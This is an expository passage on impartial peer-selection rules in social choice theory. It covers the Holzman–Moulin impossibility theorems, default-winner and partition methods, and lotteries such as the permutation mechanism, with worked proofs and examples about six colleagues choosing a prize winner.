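Holzman and Moulin argue that partition methods will rarely need the default winner. If the districts are natural ones, members will tend to vote for colleagues in their own district, so each district has a reasonable chance of producing a local winner. With many districts, at least one is very likely to do so.

In a simple model, the chance of having no local winner depends heavily on the number of districts. Suppose each member names a random colleague from her own district half the time. A group of 100, split into one district of four and 32 of three, then has no local winner only about 0.1 percent of the time. For the eight colleagues in two offices, the figure is 83 percent.

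Members also have to favour their own districts. If each member of the group of 100 nominated one person at random across all districts, very few would name a district colleague, and about 99 percent of the time no district would have a local winner. Ballots on which each member ranks all the others avoid this problem, because a ranking always contains a local vote, for whichever district colleague the member ranks highest. With random rankings, a district of three has a local winner three times out of four. Moulin, who was describing ranked ballots, states that with random opinions and districts of limited size, the chance of at least one local winner approaches certainty as the group grows. Rankings also let everyone who isn't a finalist choose between the finalists, whereas a single nomination doesn't count in the final if it names someone else.

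The argument is weakest when one person is popular everywhere. Suppose everyone in North names Eve, and so do Finn and Gail, while Hugo names Finn, and Eve names Gail. Eve has six of the seven votes she could receive, but only two come from her own office, so she is not a local winner. Nobody else is a local winner either, because North's votes all went to her. Dan therefore wins by default with no votes. Majority with default would have given Eve the prize.

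The same thing can happen in the group of 100. A member in a district of three needs the votes of both her district colleagues. If one of them names someone in another district, she can have 98 votes and still lose to a default winner with none. Larger districts prevent this. In a district of 25, she would need the votes of 13 of her 24 colleagues, so no single colleague could block her. But a majority is harder to win in a large district, especially if two or three strong candidates divide its votes.

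## What impartial rules cannot do

Under each of Holzman and Moulin's default rules, either a member with no votes can win or some member can never win, and no redesign can remove both faults. Impartiality conflicts with several modest demands, though each conflict depends on assumptions that a group may be willing to give up.

### When members may abstain

Suppose the six colleagues may each name as many others as they like, and all six submit blank ballots. A deterministic rule that must award the prize still chooses someone, say Ana. Now suppose Ana names Ben and the other ballots stay blank. Under an impartial rule, Ana's ballot cannot affect whether she wins, so she still wins with no votes, although Ben has one. Therefore, no deterministic impartial rule that always picks one winner can guarantee any positive fraction of the highest score in the many-nominations model.

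Alon and colleagues prove that allowing more winners does not solve the problem. For every fixed number of winners $k$ below $n$, any deterministic impartial rule sometimes selects $k$ members who have no votes when another member has some. Even with five winners among six people, the rule sometimes leaves out the only member with any votes.

The proof works by counting prizes. When all six slips are blank, at least one member, say Finn, gets no prize. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to vote in which Finn abstains and each of the other five either names him or abstains. In 31 of them, Finn is the only member with any votes, so a rule with a positive guarantee must give him a prize in all 31.

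Next, we can sort the 32 votes into 16 pairs that differ only in Ana's ballot. Impartiality means that Ana gets a prize in both votes of a pair or in neither, so she gets a prize an even number of times. The same is true of Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. Adding Finn's 31 prizes to these five even numbers gives an odd total. But the rule awards $k$ prizes in each of the 32 votes, and $32k$ is even. The same contradiction arises in a group of any size, but only if the number of prizes is fixed. Alon and colleagues describe a rule that avoids it by sometimes choosing fewer than $k$ winners.

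In the vote where Ana beats Ben, the group loses very little, because Ben has only one more vote than Ana. Deterministic impartial rules can do much worse in the many-nominations model, even when somebody has broad support. Cembrano and colleagues show in their paper on iterated deletion that, for every such rule, there is some vote in which everyone else names the same member and the rule chooses either a person with no votes or nobody. Allowing a rule to withhold the prize therefore does not help when members may name several people.

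### Secret ballots

In the single-nomination model with no abstentions, a rule has anonymous ballots if the winner depends only on how many votes each member receives. Holzman and Moulin prove in their Theorem 3 that if such a rule is impartial and always picks exactly one winner, it picks the same person whatever the votes.

Under an impartial rule, Ana's ballot cannot affect whether she wins. If the rule must also treat her ballot like everyone else's, the other voters' ballots lose most of their influence on whether she wins.

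The proof first shows that whether Ana wins can depend only on her own score. Suppose one vote moves from Ben to Dan while Ana's score stays the same. The rule takes no account of who cast that vote, so suppose Ana did. Her switch cannot change whether she wins. A series of such moves links any two sets of scores in which Ana has the same number of votes. (If a fourth member has all $n-1$ possible votes, Ana's is among them, so she cannot also have cast the vote that moves. Holzman and Moulin get around this by passing through another set of scores.)

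Suppose everyone receives one vote, and Finn wins. He must then win whenever he has exactly one vote. If Ana could ever win with three votes, she would have to win whenever she has three. But Ana could receive three of the six votes, Ben two and Finn one, and then both Ana and Finn would have to win. The same argument shows that no other member can win with any number of votes, so Finn always wins.

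Holzman and Moulin consider this the less severe of their two impossibility results. A group that trusts its officials can let them see who cast each ballot, as voting by district requires.

A group without trusted officials can instead use a fixed quota, which needs only the scores but can leave the prize unawarded. Olckers and Walsh report a proof by Mackenzie that quota rules are the only deterministic impartial rules that combine anonymous ballots with monotonicity, positive unanimity and equal treatment of candidates. The group can also use uniform random dictatorship, which draws one slip from the box and gives the prize to the person named on it. Ana's chance of winning is her score divided by six, and her own slip cannot name her, so the rule is impartial.

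Holzman and Moulin found a third way around these limits, which is to let each member name only certain others. They did not pursue it because the restrictions are asymmetric and limit its use.

### A favourite with everyone's vote

The more serious result, Theorem 4, is that no impartial rule that always picks one winner satisfies both positive and negative unanimity, even if each member must name exactly one other. Under any such rule, either a member whom everyone else names can lose, or a member whom nobody names can win.

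The four-member case shows how the demands collide. Allow the rule to use lots, and assume for now that it is symmetric, so that a member's chance depends on her position in the nomination graph and not on her name. Assume also that it is impartial and gives no chance to a member without votes. These assumptions fix every chance in four graphs:

| Graph | Ana names | Ben names | Cleo names | Dan names | Ana's chance | Ben's chance | Cleo's chance | Dan's chance |
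|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cleo | Dan | Ben | Ana | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | Ben | Ana | Ben | Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Cleo | Ana | Ben | Ana | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D | Cleo | Ana | Ana | Ana | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

In graph A, the votes form a circle. All four positions are alike, so each member has a chance of 1/4.

In graph B, Ana and Ben vote for each other, and each gets one other vote. Their positions are alike, and Cleo and Dan have no votes, so Ana and Ben each have a 1/2 chance of being selected.

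Graph C differs from A only in Ben's ballot, so Ben's chance must still be 1/4. It differs from B only in Ana's ballot, so her chance must still be 1/2. Dan has no votes, so Cleo gets the remaining 1/4.

Graph D differs from C only in Cleo's ballot, so Cleo keeps her 1/4 chance of winning. Ben and Dan have no votes, so Ana gets the remaining 3/4. But all three others name Ana in graph D, so positive unanimity requires her to win for certain.

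A deterministic rule cannot be symmetric, because it must pick one member from the circle in graph A although all four positions are alike. Holzman and Moulin therefore turn any rule into a symmetric one by averaging. They rename the members in every possible way, apply the rule each time, and translate the result back to the original names. If $\sigma$ is a renaming and $x^\sigma$ is the vote after it, member $i$'s average chance is

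$$\varphi_i^{sym}(x) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} \varphi_{\sigma(i)}(x^\sigma).$$

For four members, this averages over 24 renamings. The average is impartial if the original rule is, and it never chooses a member without votes if the original never does. If the original always chooses a unanimous favourite, her chance under the average is 1. But her chance in graph D can be at most 3/4, so no rule has all three properties. The original rule need not be deterministic, so the theorem also covers lotteries.

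### The pairing argument for larger groups

For $n$ members, Holzman and Moulin's Proposition 1 gives the favourite a chance of $(n-1)/n$ under the same assumptions. The proof uses votes in which some members vote for one another in a circle and everyone else votes for somebody in it.

We can describe such a vote from the position of one member of a circle of $r$ people. Let $a_d$ be the number of outsiders who name the person $d$ places after her, so that $a_r$ counts the outsiders who name her, and let $\psi(a_1,\ldots,a_r)$ be her chance of winning. A unanimous favourite is in a circle of two, and all $n-2$ outsiders name her, so we want to find $\psi(0,n-2)$.

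Only people in the circle have votes, so their chances add up to 1. Averaged over all possible lists $(a_1,\ldots,a_r)$, the chance is therefore $1/r$. There are $\binom{n-1}{r-1}$ lists, so the chances add up to

$$\frac{1}{r}\binom{n-1}{r-1} = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n}{r}.$$

A member of the circle can also make it longer by naming an outsider who names the next person, instead of naming that person herself. The outsider then joins the circle between them. Her list changes from $(a_1,a_2,\ldots,a_r)$ to $(0,a_1-1,a_2,\ldots,a_r)$. Only her ballot has changed, so her chance stays the same.

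Every list has exactly one partner of this kind, with a circle one person longer or shorter, except $(0,n-2)$. Its partner would be a circle of one, in which the favourite names herself, and the ballot does not allow that. Now add up the chances for all circles with an even number of people, and subtract those for all circles with an odd number. Each pair cancels, leaving only the favourite's chance:

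$$\psi(0,n-2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=2}^{n}(-1)^r\binom{n}{r} = \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For four members, the totals for circles of two, three and four are 3/2, 1 and 1/4. Then 3/2 − 1 + 1/4 = 3/4, as in graph D.

If a rule can draw lots, the favourite's risk of losing is small in a large group. In a group of 100, a member with all 99 possible votes can still have a 99 percent chance of winning, and the remaining 1 percent goes to the person she names, the only other member with a vote. A deterministic rule cannot split the chances this way. Six colleagues can vote in 30 ways that give one person all five possible votes, since any of the six can be the favourite and can name any of the other five. By the averaging argument, a deterministic impartial rule that never chooses a member without votes must let the favourite lose in exactly five of these 30 cases. Under majority with default-maker, these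 are the five cases in which the default-maker is the favourite, because the default-maker can never win.

### The best guarantee without chance

Theorem 4 also implies that a deterministic rule in the single-nomination model cannot guarantee more than $1/(n-1)$ of the highest score, as Cembrano and colleagues note in their paper on that model. If the rule ever chooses a member with no votes, its guarantee is zero, because somebody always has at least one vote. If it never does, then by Theorem 4 some member with $n-1$ votes must lose, and the winner has only the one vote that this member cast.

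The rule "whoever Ana names wins" achieves this limit, because its winner always has at least one vote and nobody can have more than $n-1$. For six colleagues, the best deterministic guarantee is therefore one fifth of the highest score, the same as drawing a name from a hat. Rules that combine lots with votes can guarantee at least half.

Among deterministic rules, the ratio favours "Whoever Ana names wins" over majority with default, whose guarantee is zero.

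### Which premise to give up

Each premise of Theorem 4 is necessary. If a group drops any one of them, some rule satisfies the rest:

| Premise dropped | A rule that satisfies the others | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Most votes wins | Members can gain by voting dishonestly |
| Positive unanimity | Majority with default-maker | The default-maker loses even with everyone's vote |
| Negative unanimity | Majority with default | The default can win with no votes |
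| Somebody always wins | Fixed quota above half | There is often no winner |
| Only one member wins | Plurality with runners-up | The group may need more than one prize |

Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, found the escape in the last row.

Positive unanimity is hard to argue against, but it seldom applies. If the six colleagues voted at random, the chance that one of them would receive all five possible votes would be only about 0.2 percent. A group might reasonably accept a rule that fails in that case if it does well on other votes. But a committee would find such a failure very hard to explain, since every other member had voted for the favourite.

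Negative unanimity is easier to question when each member can name only one person. Eve could get no votes even if all five of her colleagues think she is the second-best candidate. When members can name everyone they consider worthy, getting no votes is much stronger evidence against a candidate. Choosing a default winner is harder to defend than choosing Eve, because the group picked the default before anyone voted.

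One could weaken positive unanimity to No Exclusion, which requires only that each member can win on some set of ballots. Holzman and Moulin report that No Exclusion is still incompatible with impartiality and negative unanimity in groups of four. For groups of five or more, they construct a rule that satisfies all three conditions and gives every member's ballot some influence.

The six colleagues are listed in alphabetical order, with Finn last. Finn wins only if two people name the same colleague below them in the list, other than Finn, and the other voters, leaving aside that colleague and Finn, all name Finn. Otherwise, the vote of whoever Finn names is ignored, and the prize goes to the first person before Finn who has a remaining vote from someone earlier in the list. If there is no such person, Finn's nominee wins.

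Suppose Ana and Ben name Cleo, Cleo names Ana, Dan and Eve name Finn, Finn names Dan, and the rule picks Finn. If Ana switches her vote to Finn, he has three votes instead of two, but the rule now picks Cleo, who has only one. Monotonicity prevents this, and for an impartial rule it also makes No Exclusion imply positive unanimity. The rule in this example technically gives Finn a chance to win, but that is a poor reason to give up monotonicity.

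A group can also relax impartiality itself. Under the usual definition, a member's report can never affect their own result, but Olckers and Walsh describe research that requires this only when the others are truthful. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all know that Ana is best, Ben second and Cleo last, and each ranks the other two. Ana reports that Ben is better than Cleo, and Cleo reports that Ana is better than Ben. Their reports put Ben second whatever he says. This works because the three agree about the truth, so it is much less suited to a prize on which members honestly disagree.

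### Why drawing a slip keeps reappearing

Under impartiality, symmetry and negative unanimity, a unanimous favourite has the same chance of winning as under uniform random dictatorship, where the group draws one ballot at random and selects the person named on it. Holzman and Moulin report that in groups of up to four, these three axioms single out this rule for every other vote too, but with five members the axioms no longer do so.

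Suppose two of the five name each other and the other three vote in a circle. Everyone has one vote, so drawing a slip gives each person a 1/5 chance of winning. Under the rule that made Finn's extra vote harmful, the winner always comes from the group that doesn't include the last person in the order. If we average this rule over all renamings, the last person is in the trio 3/5 of the time, so each member of the pair has a 3/10 chance of winning and each member of the trio has a 2/15 chance. The averaged rule is impartial and symmetric, but it gives people with equal scores different chances.

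Olckers and Walsh report Mackenzie's proof that, among impartial rules, including those that draw lots, only uniform random dictatorship satisfies both anonymous ballots and negative unanimity. *A new axiomatic approach to the impartial nomination problem* (Edelman and Por, 2021) arrives at the same rule without strong symmetry axioms. It lets the group's membership vary and requires the rule to respond consistently and proportionally to the structure of the nominations. Edelman and Por call it surprising that such different axioms lead to the same rule.

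The result strengthens the case for drawing a slip, but only for a group that finds those axioms attractive. In the six colleagues' original vote, Ben would win half the time, Ana a third and Cleo a sixth. Giving members chances in proportion to their votes resembles a fair division of money, but a group that wants its most popular member may dislike giving Cleo any chance.

### Messages other than names

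Holzman and Moulin also study award rules, in which a member's message can be anything, such as a score sheet or a raised hand, not just a name. For two members, every deterministic impartial award rule always picks the same winner. For three, such a rule either always picks the same winner or lets one member choose between the other two.

Suppose Ana can change the winner by changing her message while Ben and Cleo keep theirs fixed. Under an impartial rule, nobody's message affects whether they themselves win, so one of Ana's messages must make Ben win and another must make Cleo win. Now suppose Cleo changes her message. If Ana favours Cleo, Cleo still wins and Ana loses, so by impartiality Ana also loses if she favours Ben. Cleo cannot make herself win in that case by changing her own message, so Ben still wins. The same reasoning applies if Ben changes his message, so Ana alone decides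 the winner.

*Simple Allocation with Correlated Types* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2023) extends this result to lotteries. With three or fewer members, every impartial rule is a random draw from deterministic impartial rules. With four or more, some randomised impartial rules cannot be produced this way, provided the members have enough possible messages. Niemeyer and Preusser also construct a case with four members in which one such rule is better than every other rule.

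Four members are also enough for everybody to have both influence and a chance to win. Holzman and Moulin adapt a rule by Kato and Ohseto in which each member has just two possible messages. Ana, Ben and Cleo each decide whether to raise a hand, and Dan shows a card marked "left" or "right":

| Hands raised | Winner if Dan shows "left" | Winner if Dan shows "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cleo | Ben |
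| Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| Ana and Ben | Ana | Ben |
| Ben and Cleo | Ben | Cleo |
| Cleo and Ana | Cleo | Ana |
| None or all three | Dan | Dan |

Suppose only Ben raises a hand and Dan shows "left". Ana wins, and she would still win if she raised her hand. Similar checks show that nobody's own signal affects whether they win. But voters don't express an opinion about who deserves the prize by raising a hand, so the unanimity axioms have no meaning for this rule. The rule shows that influence and eligibility alone are weak requirements.

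Anonymity remains a problem even with unlimited messages. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that an impartial rule must ignore the messages if all members can choose from the same ones and swapping two members' messages never changes a third member's chance of being selected. This holds even if the rule draws lots.

The proof for a deterministic rule is by contradiction. Suppose Ben's message is green, and Ana moves the prize from Cleo to Ben by changing hers from red to blue. If they swap their original messages, so that Ana sends green and Ben sends red, Cleo still wins. If Ben then changes to blue, anonymity means that only Ana or Ben can win. Ben was losing and cannot make himself win by changing his own message, so Ana wins. Now suppose both send blue. Ben won when Ana sent blue and he sent green, so he still wins after changing his own message. Ana won when she sent green and Ben sent blue,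 so she still wins after changing hers. They cannot both win the single prize, so Ana could not have moved it to Ben.

Drawing a named slip from a box avoids this result because the members choose from different sets of ballots. For example, Ben can name Ana, but Ana cannot name herself.

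## Choosing by lottery: random groups and random orders

Lotteries allow much stronger guarantees than rules that don't use chance. One lottery guarantees half of the highest score in a group of any size, even if members may abstain or name several people. No impartial rule can guarantee more under those conditions.

### Drawing one ballot

Holzman and Moulin call uniform random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and follows it, the most natural lottery for single nominations. A member with $s_i$ votes wins with probability $s_i/n$, so the winner's expected score is

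$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{n}\, s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

In the six colleagues' original vote, this comes to (9 + 4 + 1)/6, or about 2.33 votes. Ben, the favourite, has three.

The rule does much worse in large groups. Suppose 100 members vote, and one gets ten votes while ninety others get one each. There is a 90 percent chance that the drawn ballot names someone other than the favourite. The expected score is (100 + 90)/100 = 1.9, which is 19 percent of the highest score.

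No vote is worse for a group of 100. Cembrano and colleagues show in their paper on single nominations that, for a given Δ, the rule does worst when nobody except the favourite has more than one vote. It then achieves a fraction

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\Delta + \frac{n-\Delta}{\Delta}\right)$$

of the highest score, which is smallest when Δ is the square root of *n*. For 10,000 members, the guarantee is only about 2 percent. Small groups fare better, with a guarantee of 70 percent for five members and two thirds for six.

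If members can abstain and the group draws again whenever a blank slip comes up, the rule is no longer impartial. In the original example, Ana has two of the six votes, so she wins one time in three. If she handed in a blank slip, two of the five usable ballots would name her, and her chance would rise to two in five.

*Symmetry and impartial lotteries* (Mackenzie, 2015) studies what equal treatment requires of an impartial lottery with single nominations. It describes all the impartial rules that treat members alike as voters, and all those that treat them alike as candidates. Every rule of either kind amounts to a random choice from a finite list of simple rules. The paper also gives the first axiomatic characterisation of uniform random dictatorship, but the axioms do not measure how well the rule finds the most popular member.

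### Two random groups

Alon and colleagues proposed a lottery that separates the voters from the candidates:

1. Toss a fair coin for each member. Heads makes her a voter, and tails makes her a candidate.
2. Count only the votes that voters give to candidates.
3. Give the prize to the candidate with the most counted votes, and settle ties by lot. If every coin lands heads, draw the winner at random from the whole group.

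Suppose the coins make Ana, Dan and Eve voters. Ana and Eve name Ben, who is a candidate, so he wins with two counted votes. If every coin lands the other way, Ben, Cleo and Finn are the voters. Ben and Finn name fellow voters, so only Cleo's vote for Ana counts, and Ana wins.

The rule is impartial because candidates' ballots are not counted and voters cannot win. A voter can win only when everyone is a voter, and in that case the ballots do not affect the result.

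The guarantee depends on the coin flips. If the group fixed the two halves in advance, every vote might go to someone in the voter's own half, and none would be counted. A random division gives every vote the same chance of counting.

To prove a guarantee of 1/4, take a member with the highest score, Δ. She is a candidate with probability 1/2. Each of her Δ supporters is a voter with probability 1/2, whichever group she is in herself. When she is a candidate, she therefore has Δ/2 counted votes on average, and the winner has at least as many as she does. The winner's expected score is thus at least

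$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

The rule can do almost this badly. Suppose Ana names Finn and the other five colleagues abstain. Alon and colleagues settle ties by a fixed order instead of by lot, so suppose the six use alphabetical order. Finn wins if he is a candidate and Ana is a voter, which happens a quarter of the time. If both are candidates, nobody has a counted vote and Finn loses the tie because he comes last alphabetically. He can otherwise win only if all six coins land heads and he wins the draw, which has a chance of 1 in 384. This extra chance soon becomes negligible in larger groups.

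### When the favourite has more votes

The proof counts zero votes for the winner when the favourite is a voter, although the winner may have many. Fischer and Klimm take this into account.

Fix everyone's group except the favourite's. Let $v$ be the number of her supporters who are voters, and let $a$ be the highest number of counted votes that any other candidate has. If $a$ is at least $v$, the winner has at least $a$ votes, and therefore at least $v$. If $a$ is smaller than $v$, the favourite wins whenever her coin makes her a candidate. That happens half the time, so the expected score is at least Δ/2. In either case, the expected score is at least the smaller of $v$ and Δ/2.

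It remains to average over the supporters' coins. With two supporters, $v$ is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The smaller of $v$ and Δ/2 is then 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 3/4. Dividing by Δ = 2 gives a guarantee of 3/8. For any even Δ, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2^{\Delta+2}}\binom{\Delta}{\Delta/2}.$$

An odd score of three or more has the same guarantee as the even number just below it.

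| Highest score Δ | Guaranteed share of Δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.406 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.438 |
| Very large | Close to 0.5 |

A single vote is the worst case, and a group can rule it out by banning abstentions. If everyone must name one person, either each member gets exactly one vote, which makes them all equally popular, or someone gets at least two. The guarantee is therefore 3/8.

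The two-group rule cannot do better than one half, however popular the favourite is. If everyone else names only Ben, he becomes a voter half the time, and the prize goes to someone with at most one vote.

### Why no lottery can guarantee more than half

In the many-nominations model, one half is also the limit for every other impartial rule. Two small votes are enough to prove it.

In the first vote, Ana and Ben name each other and everybody else abstains. Their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/2 or less. Suppose it is Ben. (If it is Ana, swap the names.)

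In the second vote, Ben withdraws his vote for Ana. Only his own ballot has changed, so under an impartial rule his chance of winning is still at most 1/2. But he is now the only member who has received a vote, so the highest score is 1 and the winner's expected score is at most 1/2.

The proof works for any group of two or more, even if the rule is allowed to withhold the prize. But it depends on Ben's freedom to abstain. If he had to vote for somebody else, that person would receive a vote too, and a better guarantee is possible when every member must name exactly one other. The proof also uses cases where nobody gets more than one vote, and rules can do better when the favourite has many votes.

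Alon and colleagues could guarantee 1/4, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/2. They conjectured that some rule achieves 1/2. One rule they tried first eliminates a random member, then repeatedly eliminates whoever has the fewest votes from those already eliminated, until one person remains. This rule is impartial because a member's votes count only after she has been eliminated. It did very well on some difficult examples, but they found a contrived vote on which it failed badly.

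### Using more than two groups

The two-group rule wastes many votes, since a vote counts only if it goes from a member of the voting group to a member of the candidate group. Dividing the members into more groups would not help. If one of $m$ groups were picked at random to supply the winner and everybody outside it voted, a supporter of the favourite would be more likely to have a say, but the favourite would be less likely to be in the chosen group. The guarantee is $(m-1)/m^2$, which falls from 1/4 with two groups to 2/9 with three and 9 percent with ten.

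More groups do help if there are many prizes, because every group can then supply some of the winners. Alon and colleagues set the number of groups to roughly the cube root of the number of prizes. Each group gets an equal share of the prizes, and the other groups' votes decide which of its members win them. As the number of prizes grows, the winners' expected total score approaches the highest possible total.

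For a single prize, Fischer and Klimm found a method that lets a member of any group win. They assign the members at random to $k$ groups and go through the groups in order. At each stage, one member is the leader, who will win unless somebody replaces her. When a new group's turn comes, the member with the most votes from earlier groups takes the lead if she has at least as many of these votes as the current leader had on taking over. This comparison leaves out the current leader's own vote.

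With two groups, this is the rule of Alon and colleagues. The leader from the first group has no counted votes, so the best-supported member of the second group always replaces her.

With more groups, more votes count. A vote for the favourite counts if her supporter belongs to an earlier group than she does. The two are in the same group with probability 1/$k$, and otherwise each is equally likely to come first. The vote therefore counts with probability

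$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) = \frac{k-1}{2k}.$$

Fischer and Klimm prove that the rule guarantees this fraction of the highest score, which is 1/4 for two groups, 1/3 for three, 45 percent for ten and 49.5 percent for a hundred. As the number of groups grows, members become less likely to share one. In the limit, each member has her own group, and the rule takes the members one by one in random order.

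### The permutation mechanism

This limiting rule is the permutation mechanism, which proved the conjecture of Alon and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Put the members in random order. The first member becomes the leader, with a recorded score of 0.
2. Take the next member in the order, and count her votes from earlier members, leaving out any vote from the leader.
3. If this count is at least the leader's recorded score, the new member becomes the leader. Her recorded score is the number of votes she has from all earlier members, now including the old leader. If the count is lower, the old leader stays, and her recorded score does not change.
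4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for everyone else. The last leader wins the prize.

Suppose the random order for the six colleagues is Cleo, Finn, Ana, Ben, Dan, Eve. With the original votes, the count goes like this:

| Member considered | Leader and recorded score before | Earlier votes for the new member, without the leader's | Leader and recorded score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | None | None | Cleo, 0 |
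| Finn | Cleo, 0 | 0 | Finn, 0 |
| Ana | Finn, 0 | 1 | Ana, 1 |
| Ben | Ana, 1 | 1 | Ben, 2 |
| Dan | Ben, 2 | 0 | Ben, 2 |
| Eve | Ben, 2 | 0 | Ben, 2 |

Ben needs one vote to replace Ana, and he has Finn's. Once he takes the lead, Ana's vote for him counts too, so his recorded score is 2. Dan and Eve have no votes, so Ben wins.

Now suppose Ana names Dan instead. Ben still replaces her because he has Finn's vote, but his recorded score is only 1. Dan comes next with one vote, from Ana, which is enough to replace Ben. Eve has no votes, so she can't replace Dan, and he wins. Ana's switch would have won her the prize under the most-votes rule, but here it only moves the prize from Ben to Dan, and she doesn't win either way.

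### When the leader's vote counts

The rule is impartial because it never uses a member's vote while she can still win. Only earlier members' votes decide whether she takes the lead. If she does, her own vote counts only after somebody replaces her, when she can no longer win.

The comparison leaves out the leader's vote because she could otherwise use it to protect her position. Suppose the order is Cleo, Ana, Ben, Dan, Eve, Finn. Ana takes the lead with a recorded score of 1, from Cleo's vote. Ben's only vote from an earlier member is Ana's. If the comparison included it, Ben would replace Ana and go on to win, but Ana could win instead by naming Cleo, whose turn has already passed. With Ana's vote left out, Ben has no votes to compare with her score of 1, so Ana wins whomever she names.

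Ignoring the leader's vote permanently would also be a problem, because the only member with any votes could lose. Suppose Ana names Ben, everyone else abstains, and the order begins Ana, Ben, Cleo. Ana leads with a score of 0, and Ben replaces her because he also has 0 when her vote is left out. Her vote then raises his recorded score to 1, so neither Cleo nor anyone after her can replace him. If Ana's vote never counted, Cleo would match Ben's score of 0 and replace him.

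The rule is impartial for every possible order, not just on average over all orders, so a member who learned the order before voting still could not use her ballot to win. Alon and colleagues call this stronger property universal strategyproofness, and their two-group rule also has it.

### Why it guarantees one half

Fischer and Klimm first proved the guarantee by treating the rule as the limit of the group rules. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a much shorter proof. Its main step shows that the winner's score is at least the largest number of votes anyone receives from members before them in the order.

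Take any member, and suppose $j$ of the people before her name her. When her turn comes, her count is at least $j-1$, because it leaves out at most one vote, the leader's. There are two possibilities:

- If she takes the lead, all $j$ votes count and her recorded score is $j$.
- If she does not, the leader's recorded score must be higher than her count. It is a whole number greater than $j-1$, so it is at least $j$.

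Either way, the leader's recorded score is at least $j$ after her turn. It cannot fall later, because a new leader must at least match the old one's score. The winner therefore has at least $j$ votes. A tie must favour the newcomer because, if the leader kept her place, the second case would guarantee only $j-1$ votes.

Now apply this to the most popular member. She and her Δ supporters come in random order, so the number of supporters before her is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other whole number up to Δ. The winner's expected score is therefore at least

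$$\frac{1}{\Delta+1}\sum_{j=0}^{\Delta} j = \frac{\Delta}{2}.$$

When members may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee more than the permutation mechanism does. The worst case is again a single vote. If only Ana votes, and she names Ben, he wins if she comes before him in the random order and loses otherwise. Bousquet and colleagues consider this example unnatural because it requires everyone but one person to abstain.

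### The lotteries compared

The guarantees describe how the rules perform in the worst case, and the rules can compare quite differently in other votes. The table gives the winner's expected score in the six colleagues' original vote and in the group of 100 where one member has ten votes and ninety have one each.

| Rule | Six colleagues (highest score 3) | Group of 100 (highest score 10) |
|---|---|---|
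| Name from a hat | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Two random groups | 1.9 | About 5.5 |
| Permutation mechanism | 2.3 | About 8.4 |

For the six colleagues, the permutation mechanism does almost no better than drawing a slip, which is uniform random dictatorship. Over all 720 possible orders, Ben wins exactly half the time, Ana 34 percent of the time and Cleo 16 percent, compared with 50, 33 and 17 percent under uniform random dictatorship. Drawing a slip even beats the two-group rule here, because the two-group rule makes Ben ineligible half the time.

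In the larger group, the permutation mechanism does much better. Only the favourite can have more than one vote from earlier members, so she is certain to win if at least two of her ten supporters come before her, which happens in nine cases out of eleven. Drawing a slip gives her only a one in ten chance, because it doesn't compare members' vote totals. It usually selects one of the ninety members with one vote each.

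### What chance costs

The guarantee of one half is an average over the possible draws. In a single draw, the winner may have far less than half of the favourite's votes, and even a unanimous favourite can lose. Suppose all five of Ben's colleagues name him, and Ben names Cleo. Under the permutation mechanism, Ben wins unless he comes first in the order, which happens one time in six. Then nobody comes before him, so his recorded score never rises above 0, and Cleo wins with Ben's single vote.

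If Ben may abstain, the result can be worse. His chance of losing is still one in six, since his ballot cannot affect it. But when he comes first, nobody else has any votes, so each new member matches the leader's score of 0 and replaces her. The prize then goes to whoever is last in the order.

The colleagues have to accept the first draw, even when it clearly goes against the votes. If they kept drawing until the member with the most votes won, they would be applying the most-votes rule, and Ana could again gain by withholding her vote from Ben.

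They also have to be sure the draw is fair. An organiser who has read the six colleagues' ballots and can choose the order can give the prize to Ben, Ana or Cleo. The colleagues could prevent this by sealing their ballots and then drawing the order in public. If they drew it before voting, the rule would still be impartial, but some members would know their votes were useless. The last person in the order has no one after her to vote for, so she would have little reason to think carefully about her choice.

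If the prize is money, the group can avoid the lottery by paying each member a share equal to her probability of winning. This doesn't work for choosing a chair or awarding an honour that only one person can hold.

### Ballot secrecy

Uniform random dictatorship can use unsigned ballots, and the two-group rule is nearly as private. After coin flips divide the members into voters and candidates, officials can collect the voters' ballots in a single box and leave the candidates' ballots unopened.

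The permutation mechanism has to take votes one by one, and a record of its steps can reveal how members voted. Anyone who saw the table for the order Cleo, Finn, Ana, Ben, Dan, Eve could work out three of the six ballots. The first vote counted for Ana must be Cleo's, because that count leaves out Finn's. The first vote counted for Ben must then be Finn's, because Cleo voted for Ana. Ben's recorded score rises to 2 when he replaces Ana, so Ana must have voted for him too. Officials could keep the table secret, but then members would have to trust that the officials had followed the rule.

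Fischer and Klimm point out that a fixed number of groups offers some anonymity, because officials can process all the ballots from one group together and set apart only the leader's. If 100 members are divided at random into ten groups of about ten, most ballots are hidden among roughly nine others, and the guarantee is 45 percent instead of 50. Fewer groups hide each ballot among more ballots but lower the guarantee further.

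Complete anonymity can lower the guarantee much more. If a group of 100 using single nominations also requires the winner to have at least one vote, its only impartial option is uniform random dictatorship, which guarantees 19 percent. Fischer and Klimm leave open whether another rule could come close to the permutation mechanism's guarantee while keeping ballots more private.

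## Selecting a flexible number of winners

The limit of one half applies to a single prize. Lotteries can do better when a group has several places to fill, and even rules that don't use chance can give a useful guarantee if they are allowed to leave a place empty sometimes. Many real awards allow this. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm) gives the example of the Fields Medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years.

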